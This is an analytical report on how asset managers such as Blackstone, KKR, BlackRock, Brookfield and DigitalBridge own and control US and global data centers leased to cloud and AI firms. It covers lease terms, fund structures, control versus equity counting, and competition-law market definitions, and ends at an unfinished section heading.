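# Asset managers' ownership of data centers: how concentrated it is, and what that means for tenants, AI developers and regulators

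## How data-center buildings are owned, leased and used for AI

A data center is a building full of computers, together with the power supply, backup generators and cooling that keep them running. Technology companies have long built their own data centers, and specialist landlords have rented out space in others. Since about 2020, asset managers have also become owners. These firms invest other people's money, such as pension savings, and control what it buys. Blackstone, KKR, Brookfield, DigitalBridge and BlackRock (through its subsidiary Global Infrastructure Partners) have between them bought many of the companies that build data centers and lease them to cloud and AI firms.

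The US campaign group Americans for Financial Reform warns in *Private Equity and the New Silicon Rush* that private equity (funds that buy companies or large stakes in them, mostly away from the stock market) "is quickly amassing an extreme amount of market power" in the sector. This claim combines two separate questions. The first is whether a few firms control a large share of the capacity that a customer can choose from. The second is whether ownership gives those firms power over tenants, who might pay more; over smaller AI developers, who might fail to get computing at all; or over governments, which might find a handful of landlords either harder or easier to regulate. Ownership can be concentrated without giving the owners much power. For example, a firm could own a third of the buildings in a region but have leased all of them for 15 years on terms that leave it very little to decide.

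### One site, several owners

OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene, Texas, shows how many companies can be involved in a data center, from the land to the AI model. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the site's eight buildings supply 824 megawatts to the computers inside them. The industry measures data centers in megawatts because power limits what a tenant can do there more than floor space does.

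| Layer | Who can own it | Owner or supplier at Abilene | Who pays whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Developer, fund, utility or the user itself | The Lancium Clean Campus, with its own substations | Landlord or tenant pays for electricity, depending on the lease |
| Building, power equipment, cooling | Data-center company, fund, or a cloud company | Joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Oracle pays rent |
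| Chips | Cloud company or AI developer | Oracle | Oracle pays Nvidia |
| Cloud service | Usually the owner of the chips | Oracle | OpenAI pays Oracle |
| AI developer | Its own shareholders | OpenAI | Its customers pay OpenAI |

The asset manager Blue Owl invests at the building layer. Crusoe (2025), a company that develops AI data centers, announced a $15 billion joint venture with Blue Owl's funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment platform, to finance construction. JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion of that sum, according to TechSpot. Crusoe operates the facility, and Oracle has leased it for 15 years for OpenAI's use, as The Decoder reported. So Blue Owl's investors earn rent from Oracle, and OpenAI owes them nothing directly.

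Landlords usually own the land, the building shell and the equipment that lasts (generators, batteries, cooling), while tenants own the servers, storage and networking gear, which wear out or go out of date much faster, according to the *Data Center Sector Primer* (2026) from the property research firm Green Street. The shell accounts for 20 to 30 percent of development cost, while electrical, mechanical and plumbing systems can take 60 to 70 percent, according to the *Data Center E-Primer* (2026) from CREFC, the trade association for commercial property lenders.

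Tenants often spend more on a data center than its owners do. TechSpot put Oracle's planned spending on Nvidia chips for Abilene at about $40 billion, against $15 billion for the buildings. The ratio is rough, since Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the site at $31.2 billion, less than the reported chip order alone. On either figure, the tenant has the most money in the site.

A data center's user can also change while its developer stays the same. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft took over a construction project at the Abilene complex in March 2026 after OpenAI declined to pursue it, and that Crusoe remained the developer.

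Asset managers now want a bigger role in the chip layer too. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that it had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up platforms that would finance its customers' computing equipment. The platforms aim to raise more than $500 billion over time, largely from third-party investors, which would limit NVIDIA's own risk (Roytburg 2026). The final agreements had not yet been signed. If the platforms go ahead and take title to the chips, some asset managers will own, or lend against, the equipment that AI developers depend on most directly, and ownership figures that count only buildings will not include it.

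### What a lease hands over

A hyperscaler is a very large cloud or internet company, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta, that runs computing at global scale. Instead of leasing, it can self-build, which means it buys the land, puts up the data center and owns every layer. A neocloud is a newer cloud company, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips, and it often leases the buildings it puts them in.

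Data-center development has shifted toward outside funding. CREFC reports that technology companies funded 80 percent of it themselves in 2021, and that institutional capital was involved in 60 percent of it by 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable. A project can "involve" institutional capital when a pension fund holds some of its debt, so the second figure does not measure how much outsiders own.

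In colocation, a customer rents space, power and cooling for its own computers instead of building a data center. Wholesale customers rent large blocks, and retail customers rent racks or locked cages. CREFC puts a whole building leased to one technology giant in a separate category, "hyperscale". The label describes the building, which an asset manager may well own.

| Kind of lease | Typical size | Typical length | Running costs |
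|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale (one tenant) | 40 to over 100 MW | 10–15 years | Tenant pays taxes, insurance, upkeep and power on top of rent |
| Wholesale colocation | 5–40 MW | 5–10 years | Landlord covers taxes, insurance and common areas; tenant pays for metered power |
| Retail colocation | 1–10 MW | 1–3 years | One all-in price |

These are CREFC's ranges for leases signed in the main US markets in 2025. Larger blocks of capacity cost less per kilowatt, partly because the price for small customers includes more of the landlord's work.

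Leases also differ in how finished the building is at handover. Some tenants want a turnkey data center, in which the landlord does most of the work, and others want only the shell, which they fit out themselves, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). A powered shell is a building with a power connection and little else. The contract has to divide the work carefully. According to *Data Center Tenancy Agreements* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, the developer has to deliver a sound base building, the tenant has to fit it out within agreed electrical and heat limits, and a detailed technical document usually marks the boundary between their responsibilities.

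In a build-to-suit project, the customer signs a lease before the developer builds to its specification. The market-data firm DC Byte reports in *Leasing as the Strategic Lever in America's Hyperscale Build Race* that developers in the American Southeast sign their main tenants 24 to 36 months before completion, and that some of these tenants lease entire campuses. Space leased this early is called preleased. Lenders also encourage preleasing. According to CREFC, a construction loan typically requires tenants for about 60 percent of the project.

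The most important lease term for who controls a data center is triple-net, which means the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and upkeep as well as rent. Most hyperscale leases are some version of this, according to the credit rating agency KBRA (2026). KBRA also finds that under the strictest version, operating control and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment are passing to the tenant. In the most extreme cases, the tenant runs everything and the landlord keeps only limited rights. Some tenants want this because it keeps the landlord out once the shell is built, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

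Not every lease goes that far. The law firm Orrick writes in *Data Centers* (2026) that data-center landlords, unlike landlords in an ordinary triple-net lease, supply significant services throughout the term. Orrick and KBRA disagree partly because KBRA studied large hyperscale leases, while Orrick was advising tenants in general. An owner that runs the cooling and controls access to the building has power over its tenant that an owner who only collects rent lacks, and the property deed doesn't show which kind of owner a building has.

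### How a fund owns a building

An asset manager sets up a fund, chooses what it buys and when it sells, and steers the companies it owns. Outside investors supply most of the money. These are mainly pension schemes, insurers and sovereign wealth funds, which commit a sum at the start and then have little say over individual purchases. KKR raised $19.2 billion this way for a single infrastructure fund, as Cabral (2026) reported in *KKR raises $19.2bn for biggest infrastructure fund focused on western markets*. The fund's targets include digital infrastructure, energy and industry.

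There are usually several companies between the fund and the building. The law firm Pillsbury's *Guide to Data Centers* (2026) describes Blackacre, a composite of centers the firm's lawyers have worked on. A subsidiary of an investment fund, set up for this one property, owns the land and buildings. It leases them to an operating company affiliated with the developer, which leases space inside to technology firms. Those tenants might therefore go years without seeing the fund's name.

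Funds that want more than one site buy or start a platform, an operating company such as QTS or CyrusOne that uses the fund's money to develop and lease more data centers. In June 2026, KKR launched a platform called Helix Digital Infrastructure, with more than $10 billion in commitments and led by a former chief executive of Amazon's cloud business. Its partners include Nvidia and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, according to The Real Deal's *Billions flow across data center deals despite headwinds* (2026).

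When a purchase is too big for one fund, the manager invites co-investors to put money directly into the deal. The group behind the planned $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers includes two sovereign investors, Temasek and the Kuwait Investment Authority, as well as Microsoft, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and Nvidia, according to S&P Global's *Private equity investment surge sends US data center deals to 5-year high* (2026). Microsoft and xAI need data centers for their own AI, and Nvidia sells the chips that go inside, so a landlord's investors can also be potential customers. Orrick advises tenants to check who owns their landlord, in case one of the investors is a competitor.

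The manager of an ordinary fund has two reasons to sell. The manager typically earns a yearly fee on the money it manages plus a share of the profits, and it receives most of that share only when the fund sells at a gain. The fund is also usually closed-end, meaning it has a fixed life, often around ten years, by the end of which investors expect their money back. CREFC puts the usual time horizon for an investment in an operating platform at five to seven years. On that timetable, companies that funds bought in 2021 and 2022 should come up for sale between 2026 and 2029. Hyperscale leases last 10 to 15 years, so a tenant can expect its building to change hands during the lease. Orrick reports that data-center leases often bar the landlord from selling without the tenant's consent.

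A permanent fund or a listed trust is under no such pressure. An investor who wants to leave a listed trust sells the shares to somebody else, and the trust keeps its buildings. Blackstone created a listed trust in 2026, the Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust. It sold 87.5 million shares at $20 each, and they began trading on the New York Stock Exchange in May, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher in *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Completes Initial Public Offering* (2026). The trust had not yet bought any buildings when it published its *Company Presentation* (2026).

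A Blackstone subsidiary manages the trust, although Blackstone and its employees put up 11 percent of the money raised in the offering and most of the directors are independent. If a Blackstone fund sold a data center to the trust, the legal owner would change but Blackstone would still make the decisions. Anyone who treats sales as a sign that ownership is spreading out therefore needs to check whether the buyer and seller have the same manager.

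### What investors want from these buildings

According to its presentation, the trust seeks new buildings in established US markets, leased for 10 to 20 years to hyperscalers with investment-grade credit ratings. The leases it wants are mainly triple-net, with rent rising 2 to 3 percent a year. It aims for a first-year return of 5.75 to 7 percent on the purchase price and assumes a price of about $15 million per megawatt.

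On those numbers, a 60-megawatt building costs $900 million. The first year's rent, at 6 percent of that cost, is $54 million, and if it rises 2.5 percent a year it reaches about $76 million in year 15. Over the 15 years the tenant pays roughly $968 million, so the owner collects slightly more than the purchase price, before interest and fees, and still has the building and its power connection. Their value will then depend on demand for 15-year-old data centers, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

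Until then the owner's income depends mainly on whether the tenant pays. A promise from Microsoft to pay a fixed sum every month for 15 years is much like a Microsoft bond, and lenders treat it that way. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes how landlords sell bonds that are repaid from the rent. The credit of the tenant, or of whoever guarantees the rent, caps the rating those bonds can get, and the details of the lease move the rating within that limit. A right to leave early without cause is a "non-starter", any reduction in leased space or power hurts the rating, and rating agencies give little or no weight to renewals that the tenant may decline.

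Clifford Chance compares two projects by the same sponsor that came to market about six weeks apart. At Beacon Point in Texas, a hyperscaler with an investment-grade rating leased the space directly. At River Bend in Louisiana, a hyperscaler guaranteed the rent of an unrated tenant. Investors accepted a yield about 0.2 percentage points lower on Beacon Point. The firm says the gap is consistent with a reward for the stronger lease credit but doesn't claim proof, since the timing and the construction protections also differed.

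Neoclouds seldom have such ratings, which affects their lease terms. A property lawyer told Facilities Dive that because neocloud projects need financing, landlords are removing termination rights from leases and seeking more say over the design of the building shell.

Pension funds and insurers owe payments decades ahead, so a long, fixed income suits them. PREA, the pension investors' property association, says net leases produce "bond-like income streams" for such investors. Past returns have also helped attract them. The index and data company MSCI, in *The Rise and Concentration Risk of Data Centers in Private Markets* (2026), calculates that closed-end funds' data-center investments returned 23.8 percent a year from mid-2011 to the third quarter of 2025, against 12.5 percent for private infrastructure overall and 10.1 percent for listed shares. Since the start of 2023, however, those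 investments have returned 19.2 percent a year and listed shares 21.2 percent, so the recent case for data centers depends more on the leases than on beating the stock market.

The hyperscalers need the money. The five largest spent $415 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the trust's presentation cites a forecast of $804 billion for 2026. An AI data center can cost $20 million or more per megawatt without chips, and the tenant's equipment can double that, according to CREFC World (2026), the association's magazine. At $20 million per megawatt and with no borrowing, KKR's entire $19.2 billion fund would pay for about 960 megawatts, a little more than the Abilene site, which is why funds also use loans and co-investors.

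### How much money has gone in

MSCI valued the data-center holdings of closed-end funds at $122 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The total covers 584 companies and assets, including software suppliers, network companies and cloud providers as well as landlords. The 200 holdings that physically operate data centers account for about $81.5 billion. The "concentration risk" in MSCI's title is a warning to pension trustees that their infrastructure, property and private-equity funds may all depend on demand for computing. It does not concern market power.

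Funds with some exposure to digital infrastructure raised over $100 billion in 2025, twice the 2024 total and about half of all infrastructure fundraising, according to the data firm Preqin. That total could include funds that invest mostly in other assets, such as toll roads.

One deal accounts for most of the apparent concentration in S&P Global's figures for US data-center investment in 2025. Private equity supplied $45.7 billion of the $63.35 billion total, or 72 percent, but $40 billion of that was the Aligned deal, which was still only planned when S&P Global published the figure. Without it, private equity's share is about 24 percent, or $5.7 billion of $23.35 billion. The total also leaves out most of what hyperscalers spend on their own sites. Their spending was $415 billion, far more than the total even after allowing for the chips and foreign projects that sum includes.

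According to Americans for Financial Reform, private equity accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the value of data-center deals from 2022 to 2024. This is good evidence that private equity dominates buying, but weak evidence that any one investor dominates ownership. The group lists fifteen firms with four or more deals, led by DigitalBridge with 11, and those firms compete with one another for sites and tenants. However, a count of deals gives a $5 million purchase the same weight as a $15 billion one.

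Valuations are also hard to compare. Blackstone values its data-center business at $185 billion, which is 152 percent of MSCI's total for all the closed-end funds it tracks. That percentage isn't a market share, because the two firms count differently. Blackstone includes the full value of each property, including its partners' shares and projects under construction that have signed leases, while MSCI includes only the value of the funds' own stakes. Megawatts are a better unit for comparison, as long as it is clear which firm controls them.

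## Working out who controls each data center

A data center usually carries the name of its operator, the company that runs the building and deals with tenants. The firm that decides whether to expand the operator, load it with debt or sell it may be several companies away. Finding that firm means going from the operator to its holding company, then to the fund or funds that own the holding company, then to the manager that runs the funds, and finally to the manager's parent, if it has one.

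### From the gate to the decision-maker

An operator's brand can hide its owner. A data center in São Paulo may be listed under the name ODATA, but ODATA belongs to Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas company, and changed hands along with it in July 2026, as TeleSíntese's *Consórcio conclui compra da Aligned Data Centers por US$ 40 bilhões* (2026) reported. An operator may also own only part of the site it runs, as Crusoe does at Abilene. Most rankings of data-center companies list operators, so ranking the owners takes more work.

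Land records come next, but they usually name only a single-property subsidiary, as in Pillsbury's Blackacre example. Merger notices, loan documents and the press releases buyers and sellers issue when a deal closes are more useful because they describe the holding company whose board makes the decisions. Control depends on which shareholders can appoint that board's members or veto its decisions. A common mistake is to treat every shareholder as a controlling one. For example, KKR bought about 14 percent of STT GDC, a Singapore data-center company, in 2024, but the company's Singaporean parent kept control.

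Counting by fund leads to the opposite mistake, because one manager can split a single investment among several funds. Until June 2026, Blackstone's stake in three data centers in Virginia belonged to funds from its real estate, infrastructure and "tactical opportunities" businesses, according to the joint announcement by Blackstone and the data-center landlord Digital Realty. Counting those funds separately would have made one large investor look like three modest ones.

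Another company may also have bought the manager that runs the funds. BlackRock bought Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) in October 2024, and Blue Owl bought IPI Partners, the manager behind the platform STACK Infrastructure, in January 2025. Neither purchase changed a lease, a deed or the name on a building, so a record of data-center sales would miss both.

Every ownership record therefore needs a date. Large deals take months to close, and the seller keeps control until then. The buyers of Aligned announced their purchase in October 2025 and completed it in July 2026. Many articles described them as the owners before the deal closed.

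### Equity share or control

Suppose a manager puts up 2 percent of a fund's money, the fund owns 60 percent of a platform, and the platform runs 500 megawatts of data centers. The manager's own share is 6 megawatts (0.02 × 0.6 × 500), and the fund's share is 300. If the fund's 60 percent lets the manager choose the platform's board, the manager controls all 500.

A pension trustee who wants to know how far the scheme depends on data centers needs the equity share, but a tenant negotiating a lease needs the control figure, because the platform bargains as one company however its equity is split. Claims about market power are mostly about bargaining, so control is the better basis for testing them. Equity share still matters because it determines how much of any extra rent the controlling firm and its clients would keep.

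Control means the power to make a company's main decisions, such as its budget, its business plan and its choice of chief executive. One firm has sole control if it can make them alone. Two or more owners have joint control if each can block them, so a 20 percent shareholder with a veto over the budget can have joint control, while a 40 percent shareholder without one may have none. Vetoes over winding up the company or issuing new shares don't give control, since they only protect a minority shareholder's investment.

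The shareholder agreements that contain these rights are nearly always private, but merger authorities can ask to see them, and a short clearance notice sometimes shows who has control. The European Commission approved "joint control" of Yondr, a data-center developer, by DigitalBridge and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ, according to EU Reporter's *Commission clears acquisition of Yondr by CDPQ and DigitalBridge*. Counting Yondr as DigitalBridge's alone would leave out CDPQ, which can block Yondr's plans.

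BlackRock's index funds hold shares in most large listed companies, including data-center landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty. Those funds vote at shareholder meetings but don't choose the chief executive or approve leases. They belong in a study of common ownership (one investor holding stakes in competing companies), but including them in a count of control would greatly overstate how many data centers BlackRock controls.

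### What the five managers hold

The capacity figures in this table come from *Top 25 Largest Data Center Companies in the U.S.* (2026), by the market-research firm ABI Research. They cover computing power running in the United States in 2025 and leave out sites abroad or under construction.

| Manager | Platform | Bought | Main co-owners | Type of control | Active US capacity, MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
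| Blackstone | QTS | 2021 | None known; several Blackstone funds hold it | Sole | 811 |
| Blackstone | AirTrunk (Asia-Pacific) | 2024 | CPP Investments, a Canadian pension manager | Blackstone holds a large majority | Outside US |
| Blackstone | Joint ventures with Digital Realty (Virginia, Paris, Frankfurt) | 2023 | Digital Realty | Shared; terms vary by site | Not published separately |
| Blackstone | Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust | Listed May 2026 | Public shareholders | Blackstone manages it | None at listing |
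| KKR | CyrusOne | 2022 | GIP (BlackRock) | Joint | 674 |
| KKR | STT GDC (mainly Asia) | About 14% in 2024; agreed in February 2026 to buy the rest with Singtel | Singtel | Minority until the second deal closes | Outside US |
| KKR | Global Technical Realty (Europe) | Founded 2020 | Minority investors | KKR leads | Outside US |
| BlackRock (GIP) | CyrusOne | 2022 by GIP; BlackRock since October 2024 | KKR | Joint | 674 (the same 674) |
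| BlackRock (GIP) | Aligned | July 2026 | AI Infrastructure Partnership, MGX | GIP leads; split unpublished | 548 |
| Brookfield | Compass | 2023 | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan | Shared; terms unpublished | Outside the top 25 |
| Brookfield | Centersquare | 2024, by merging two companies it owned | None known | Sole | 229 |
| Brookfield | Data4 (Europe) | 2023 | None known | Sole | Outside US |
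| Brookfield | Ascenty (Latin America) | 2019 | Digital Realty | Joint | Outside US |
| DigitalBridge | DataBank | 2016 | AustralianSuper, Ardian, Swiss Life, others | Shared; terms unpublished | 544 |
| DigitalBridge | Switch | 2022 | IFM Investors, Aware Super | Shared; terms unpublished | 445 |
| DigitalBridge | Vantage | 2017 | Silver Lake, sovereign and pension funds | Shared; terms unpublished | 314 |
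| DigitalBridge | Yondr | 2025 | CDPQ | Joint | Not in the top 25 |

Adding up the last column for each manager gives 1,303 megawatts for DigitalBridge, 1,222 for BlackRock, 811 for Blackstone, 674 for KKR and 229 for Brookfield. Together these come to 4,239 megawatts, which is 19 percent more than the 3,565 the platforms have, because CyrusOne is counted twice.

DigitalBridge's lead also depends on how capacity is assigned to owners. It shares all three of its large US platforms with other investors, and the agreements that would show whether it can make decisions alone are private. If its funds held 40 percent of each platform, its equity share would be about 521 megawatts, well below Blackstone's 811. The ranking by control could still be right, but it is less certain than the capacity figures make it look.

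Some data centers don't belong to a platform. Blackstone announced in April 2026 that it would be the majority equity investor in a $16 billion Stargate data center that Related Digital is developing in Saline Township, Michigan, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Private equity cash fuels data center buildout* (2026). A search for Blackstone platforms such as QTS and AirTrunk would not find it.

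### CyrusOne: one company, two deciders

KKR and GIP bought CyrusOne together in 2022 and took it private. When BlackRock bought GIP two years later, it also acquired GIP's say over CyrusOne. KKR's position and the leases did not change. CyrusOne's 674 megawatts can be counted in three ways.

| Method | KKR | BlackRock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capacity to each controlling owner | 674 | 674 | 1,348 |
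| Equity share, if the two held equal stakes | 337 | 337 | 674 |
| One joint entry under both names | 674 together | 674 together | 674 |

The equal split is an assumption, and smaller investors also hold some of the equity. Counting the full capacity for each owner is a reasonable way to estimate how much BlackRock could influence, but adding BlackRock's total to KKR's would count CyrusOne twice. Splitting capacity by equity gives the right total but treats CyrusOne as two 337-megawatt landlords, although it negotiates as one company. The joint entry is the best of the three for measuring a market.

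Listing CyrusOne under both KKR and BlackRock, rather than BlackRock alone, also reflects KKR's role as a check on BlackRock. BlackRock now has a say in both CyrusOne and Aligned, which compete for some of the same tenants, and in principle it might prefer that they not undercut each other. KKR is not among Aligned's named buyers, so if CyrusOne turned away a tenant and Aligned signed it, KKR would lose the rent and gain nothing from Aligned. KKR therefore has good reason to block any plan to limit competition between the two companies.

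### Aligned: who bought it, and how much is running

Aligned Data Centers (2026) announced on July 21, 2026 that the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX and GIP had acquired all of its equity. The $40 billion price included the company's debt. The sellers were funds run by Macquarie Asset Management, together with co-investors. Macquarie had owned Aligned since 2018.

The three buyers overlap. AIP's founders are BlackRock, GIP, MGX, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners* (2025), an announcement by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised the buyers. BlackRock is therefore involved three times, once as a founder of AIP and twice through GIP, which is both a founder of AIP and a direct buyer. MGX, an AI investment company that the Abu Dhabi sovereign fund Mubadala set up, is also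 both a founder of AIP and a direct buyer.

It is harder to tell how much control the other investors, such as the Kuwait Investment Authority, have. The law firm Milbank advised Wren House, the authority's direct infrastructure arm, on the purchase (Milbank, 2026). Wren House is not one of the three named buyers, so it presumably invested through one of them. Such an investor may have a large stake but no vote on what Aligned builds.

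The buyers have not published how they split the equity, but control of Aligned depends less on the split than on the rules inside AIP. Suppose AIP, MGX and BlackRock's GIP each bought a third. If BlackRock makes AIP's decisions, it directs two thirds of the votes, and MGX is a minority shareholder with at most some protections. If AIP can act only with MGX's consent, MGX can block AIP's third of the votes as well as casting its own, and the two firms probably have joint control. Bloomberg's *BlackRock's GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) described the buyers as led by GIP, which fits the first arrangement better but doesn't rule out the second. On that evidence, Aligned belongs under BlackRock, with a note that MGX may be able to block decisions.

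Claims that Microsoft and Nvidia have control need more caution, because being founders of AIP, an investment partnership, doesn't by itself give them a say over each company it buys. ABI Research described the deal as a purchase by "NVIDIA, Microsoft, and BlackRock", which names the two founders first and omits MGX, a direct buyer.

Aligned also shows how planned capacity can be mistaken for running capacity. Its announcement lists 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts of "operational and planned capacity". ABI Research counted 548 megawatts running in the US in 2025, less than a tenth as much. ABI's figure leaves out the sites in Brazil, Mexico and Chile, but they can't plausibly account for a gap of almost 6 gigawatts, so most of the 6.4 gigawatts must be land, permits, contracts and construction.

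Growth figures also mix operating and planned capacity. Macquarie Asset Management (2026) reported that Aligned went from two operating facilities with 85 megawatts in 2018 to 6.4 gigawatts "operational and planned", a 75-fold increase. Operating capacity alone grew about sixfold, or somewhat more with Latin America included. That is still fast, and it is the relevant figure for how much a customer could have leased from Aligned.

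### DigitalBridge: what SoftBank bought

The Japanese technology investor SoftBank Group agreed on December 29, 2025 to buy all of DigitalBridge's common stock for $16 a share in cash (SoftBank Group, 2025). The companies valued the deal at about $4.0 billion and said that DigitalBridge would remain "a separately managed platform" under its chief executive, Marc Ganzi. SoftBank has since said that it completed the purchase on September 30, 2026 and that DigitalBridge is now a controlled subsidiary (Telecompaper, *SoftBank completes USD 3.1 bn acquisition of DigitalBridge*, 2026).

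The two reported prices, $3.1 billion and $4.0 billion, appear to be for the same deal. The first is probably what SoftBank paid for about 194 million shares at $16 each, while the second includes debt.

SoftBank bought only the manager, DigitalBridge, so neither price is the value of the data centers. DigitalBridge manages about $108 billion of assets for its investors, including data centers, mobile towers and fiber networks. The purchase gave SoftBank authority over about $27 of assets for every dollar of the deal's value.

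One argument for now counting Vantage, Switch and DataBank as SoftBank's is that whoever owns all of a company's common stock can normally choose its directors, and through them its chief executive. SoftBank also plans to be the anchor investor in DigitalBridge's future funds and to pass it infrastructure and power deals, Ganzi told the Financial Times, according to 凤凰网's *英媒：孙正义AI雄心超出软银承受能力，拿什么控制"三层蛋糕"？* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. He described DigitalBridge as the power and data-center layer of SoftBank's AI strategy, beneath its holdings in the chip designer Arm and in OpenAI.

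SoftBank's purchase of DigitalBridge could lead the platforms to buy electricity from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, or to use more chips based on Arm's designs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). SoftBank is also planning its own American neocloud, SB Neo (Baldock, 2026, *SoftBank completes $3.1bn purchase of DigitalBridge*), which will need data centers.

However, Ganzi said DigitalBridge would stay independent and keep raising money from outside investors. Those investors limit SoftBank's ability to favor its own companies. A manager has legal duties to the clients of its existing funds, and cheap leases for SoftBank's companies would come at those clients' expense. Co-owners would object too. IFM Investors, which co-owns Switch, has no reason to let it subsidize a SoftBank business.

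It therefore makes sense to list DigitalBridge as the decision-maker and SoftBank as its parent from September 30, 2026. The best evidence for treating SoftBank as the decision-maker would be SoftBank staff on the committee that approves DigitalBridge's investments, or leases and power contracts on unusual terms between the platforms and SoftBank's own companies. Until such evidence appears, attributing 1,303 megawatts to SoftBank would overstate what it is known to decide.

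### Correcting a published list

The Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an American advocacy group, published the most convenient public list of owners in May 2026. It took ABI Research's list of the 25 largest US data-center companies and added a column headed "PE Owners", which has entries for twelve of them. The group concluded that private equity firms own, or have large joint ventures with, nearly half of the 25. The subheading above that passage gives the figure as half and omits the joint ventures.

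CoreSite and Digital Realty should come off the list of twelve. CoreSite appears under Stonepeak, an infrastructure investor, but American Tower, a publicly traded company that owns mobile-phone masts, bought CoreSite in 2021 and then sold Stonepeak a minority stake. DataCentre Magazine's *Top100 Companies 2025* (2025) labels it "An American Tower Company". Digital Realty is also publicly traded, and its joint venture with Blackstone covers only particular sites. Listing the joint venture beside all 686 of Digital Realty's megawatts could lead readers to credit Blackstone with buildings in which it has no stake.

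Without those two, the list falls from twelve companies with a combined 5,403 megawatts to ten with 4,386. The group's broader point, that private funds own much of the leased capacity in the US, still holds.

The list showed Aligned under BlackRock, the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek two months before the sale closed, when Macquarie still controlled it. That entry is now roughly right, though it leaves out MGX. DigitalBridge's three entries have gone out of date and should now name SoftBank as the parent.

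The column also mixes firms that run companies with firms that only invest in them. It names seven firms beside Vantage, so counting Vantage's 314 megawatts once for each would give 2,198 megawatts. One of the seven, Pantheon Infrastructure, also appears beside CyrusOne, and nothing in the list distinguishes its position there from KKR's. Including stakes and dates, which the list omits, would fix most of these problems.

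### Blackstone's sale in Virginia, and the other large owners

Digital Realty agreed on June 30, 2026 to buy Blackstone's interest in three 96-megawatt data centers in Northern Virginia (Coen, 2026, *Blackstone Sells Three NoVA Data Centers to Digital Realty for $3.5B*). Blackstone held 80 percent of two of them, in Manassas, and 50 percent of the third, in Sterling.

How much Blackstone sold depends on the measure. By megawatts, its equity share was 201.6 out of 288, or 70 percent. The companies' announcement gives a "blended 64% equity interest", presumably because it weights the sites by the value of the owners' equity. A count based on control might treat all 288 megawatts as sold. A count of running capacity would show a much smaller sale, because the buildings were leased but unfinished. The companies expected two of them to be fully running and earning rent in the first half of 2027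 and the third a year later.

Blackstone took $2.3 billion of the $3.5 billion price in Digital Realty shares, and the two companies still share other sites in Northern Virginia, Paris and Frankfurt. The shares give Blackstone a financial interest in Digital Realty's whole business, which belongs in a count of equity but not in a count of control.

This sale moved buildings from private funds to a listed landlord, while Macquarie's sale of Aligned moved a company from one group of private funds to another. In July 2026, the investment firm TPG was considering a similar purchase of Netrality, another Macquarie data-center company, at a valuation of $2 billion to $3 billion, according to Mergers & Acquisitions' *TPG Reportedly Eyes Acquisition of Netrality Data Centers From Macquarie* (2026). Sales between private funds don't change private equity's total, but they can raise or lower any one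 manager's share.

Macquarie remains a large owner without Aligned. Besides Netrality, it jointly controls Prime Data Centers with the asset manager Ares and Data Realty Group, under a purchase that the European Commission cleared in March 2025 (IEU Monitoring, 2025). Blue Owl has STACK, which has 410 megawatts running in the US, and its part of Abilene. The Swedish manager EQT bought EdgeConneX in 2020. Stonepeak controls the operator Cologix and has a minority stake in CoreSite. Apollo is the listed owner of TierPoint, and Morgan Stanley's infrastructure arm shares Flexential with GI Partners.

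Pension and sovereign funds have invested in many of these companies. AustralianSuper has invested in both DataBank and Vantage, and the sovereign funds of Singapore and Abu Dhabi have invested in Vantage. Most of these investors are probably passive, but the type of investor is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. CDPQ, a pension manager, can block Yondr's plans, while Pantheon, a professional investment firm, seems to have no comparable power over CyrusOne.

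## Measuring how concentrated ownership is

Blackstone's QTS runs 811 megawatts in the United States. That is 11 percent of the capacity of the 17 biggest US landlords, 5 percent of all US data-center capacity by one count, and 2 percent of North American capacity by another. These percentages don't help a hospital in Chicago that needs somewhere to put its servers, because most of the buildings counted are too far away.

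Competition authorities define a market before they calculate shares. The market is the set of suppliers that a customer could realistically switch to if its current supplier raised the price. For data centers, authorities must decide how far away an alternative can be and whether a data center the customer builds for itself counts as one.

### Colocation within 50 kilometers of a city

The European Commission's *Case M.9843* (2020), a decision about a Welsh data center, sets out a definition. Colony Capital, now DigitalBridge, and PSP, which invests Canadian public servants' pensions, wanted joint control of Next Generation Data (NGD). NGD's only site, in Newport, had 72 megawatts to sell.

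The Commission counted colocation in third-party data centers and left out in-house ones. In an earlier case, Equinix's purchase of Telecity, it had reasoned that an in-house data center takes expertise and heavy investment, so customers who moved their servers in-house would lose a specialist's economies of scale. It declined to separate wholesale from retail or to divide the market by type of customer, so a law firm renting two racks and Microsoft renting a whole building are in the same market.

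The geographic market is a metropolitan area, within about 50 kilometers of the city center. Most customers look for space in a particular city, and the Commission gave three reasons for the distance. Customers' technicians have to be able to reach the building to install and repair equipment. Network companies cluster in cities, which keeps connections to other firms fast. And 50 kilometers is about as far from the center as a customer can be and still link to another data center by dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many signals down one optical fiber on different wavelengths of light. Most market participants who gave the Commission a view said they bought colocation within that distance.

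Colony Capital already controlled companies with data centers in Portsmouth and Feltham, west London. Both sites are about 150 kilometers or more from Newport, so Colony Capital had no share of the Newport market before the purchase. The deal gave it and PSP control of NGD's share without removing a competitor. If the market had been defined as the whole UK, all three sites would have counted together.

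### Why the rule fits AI campuses badly

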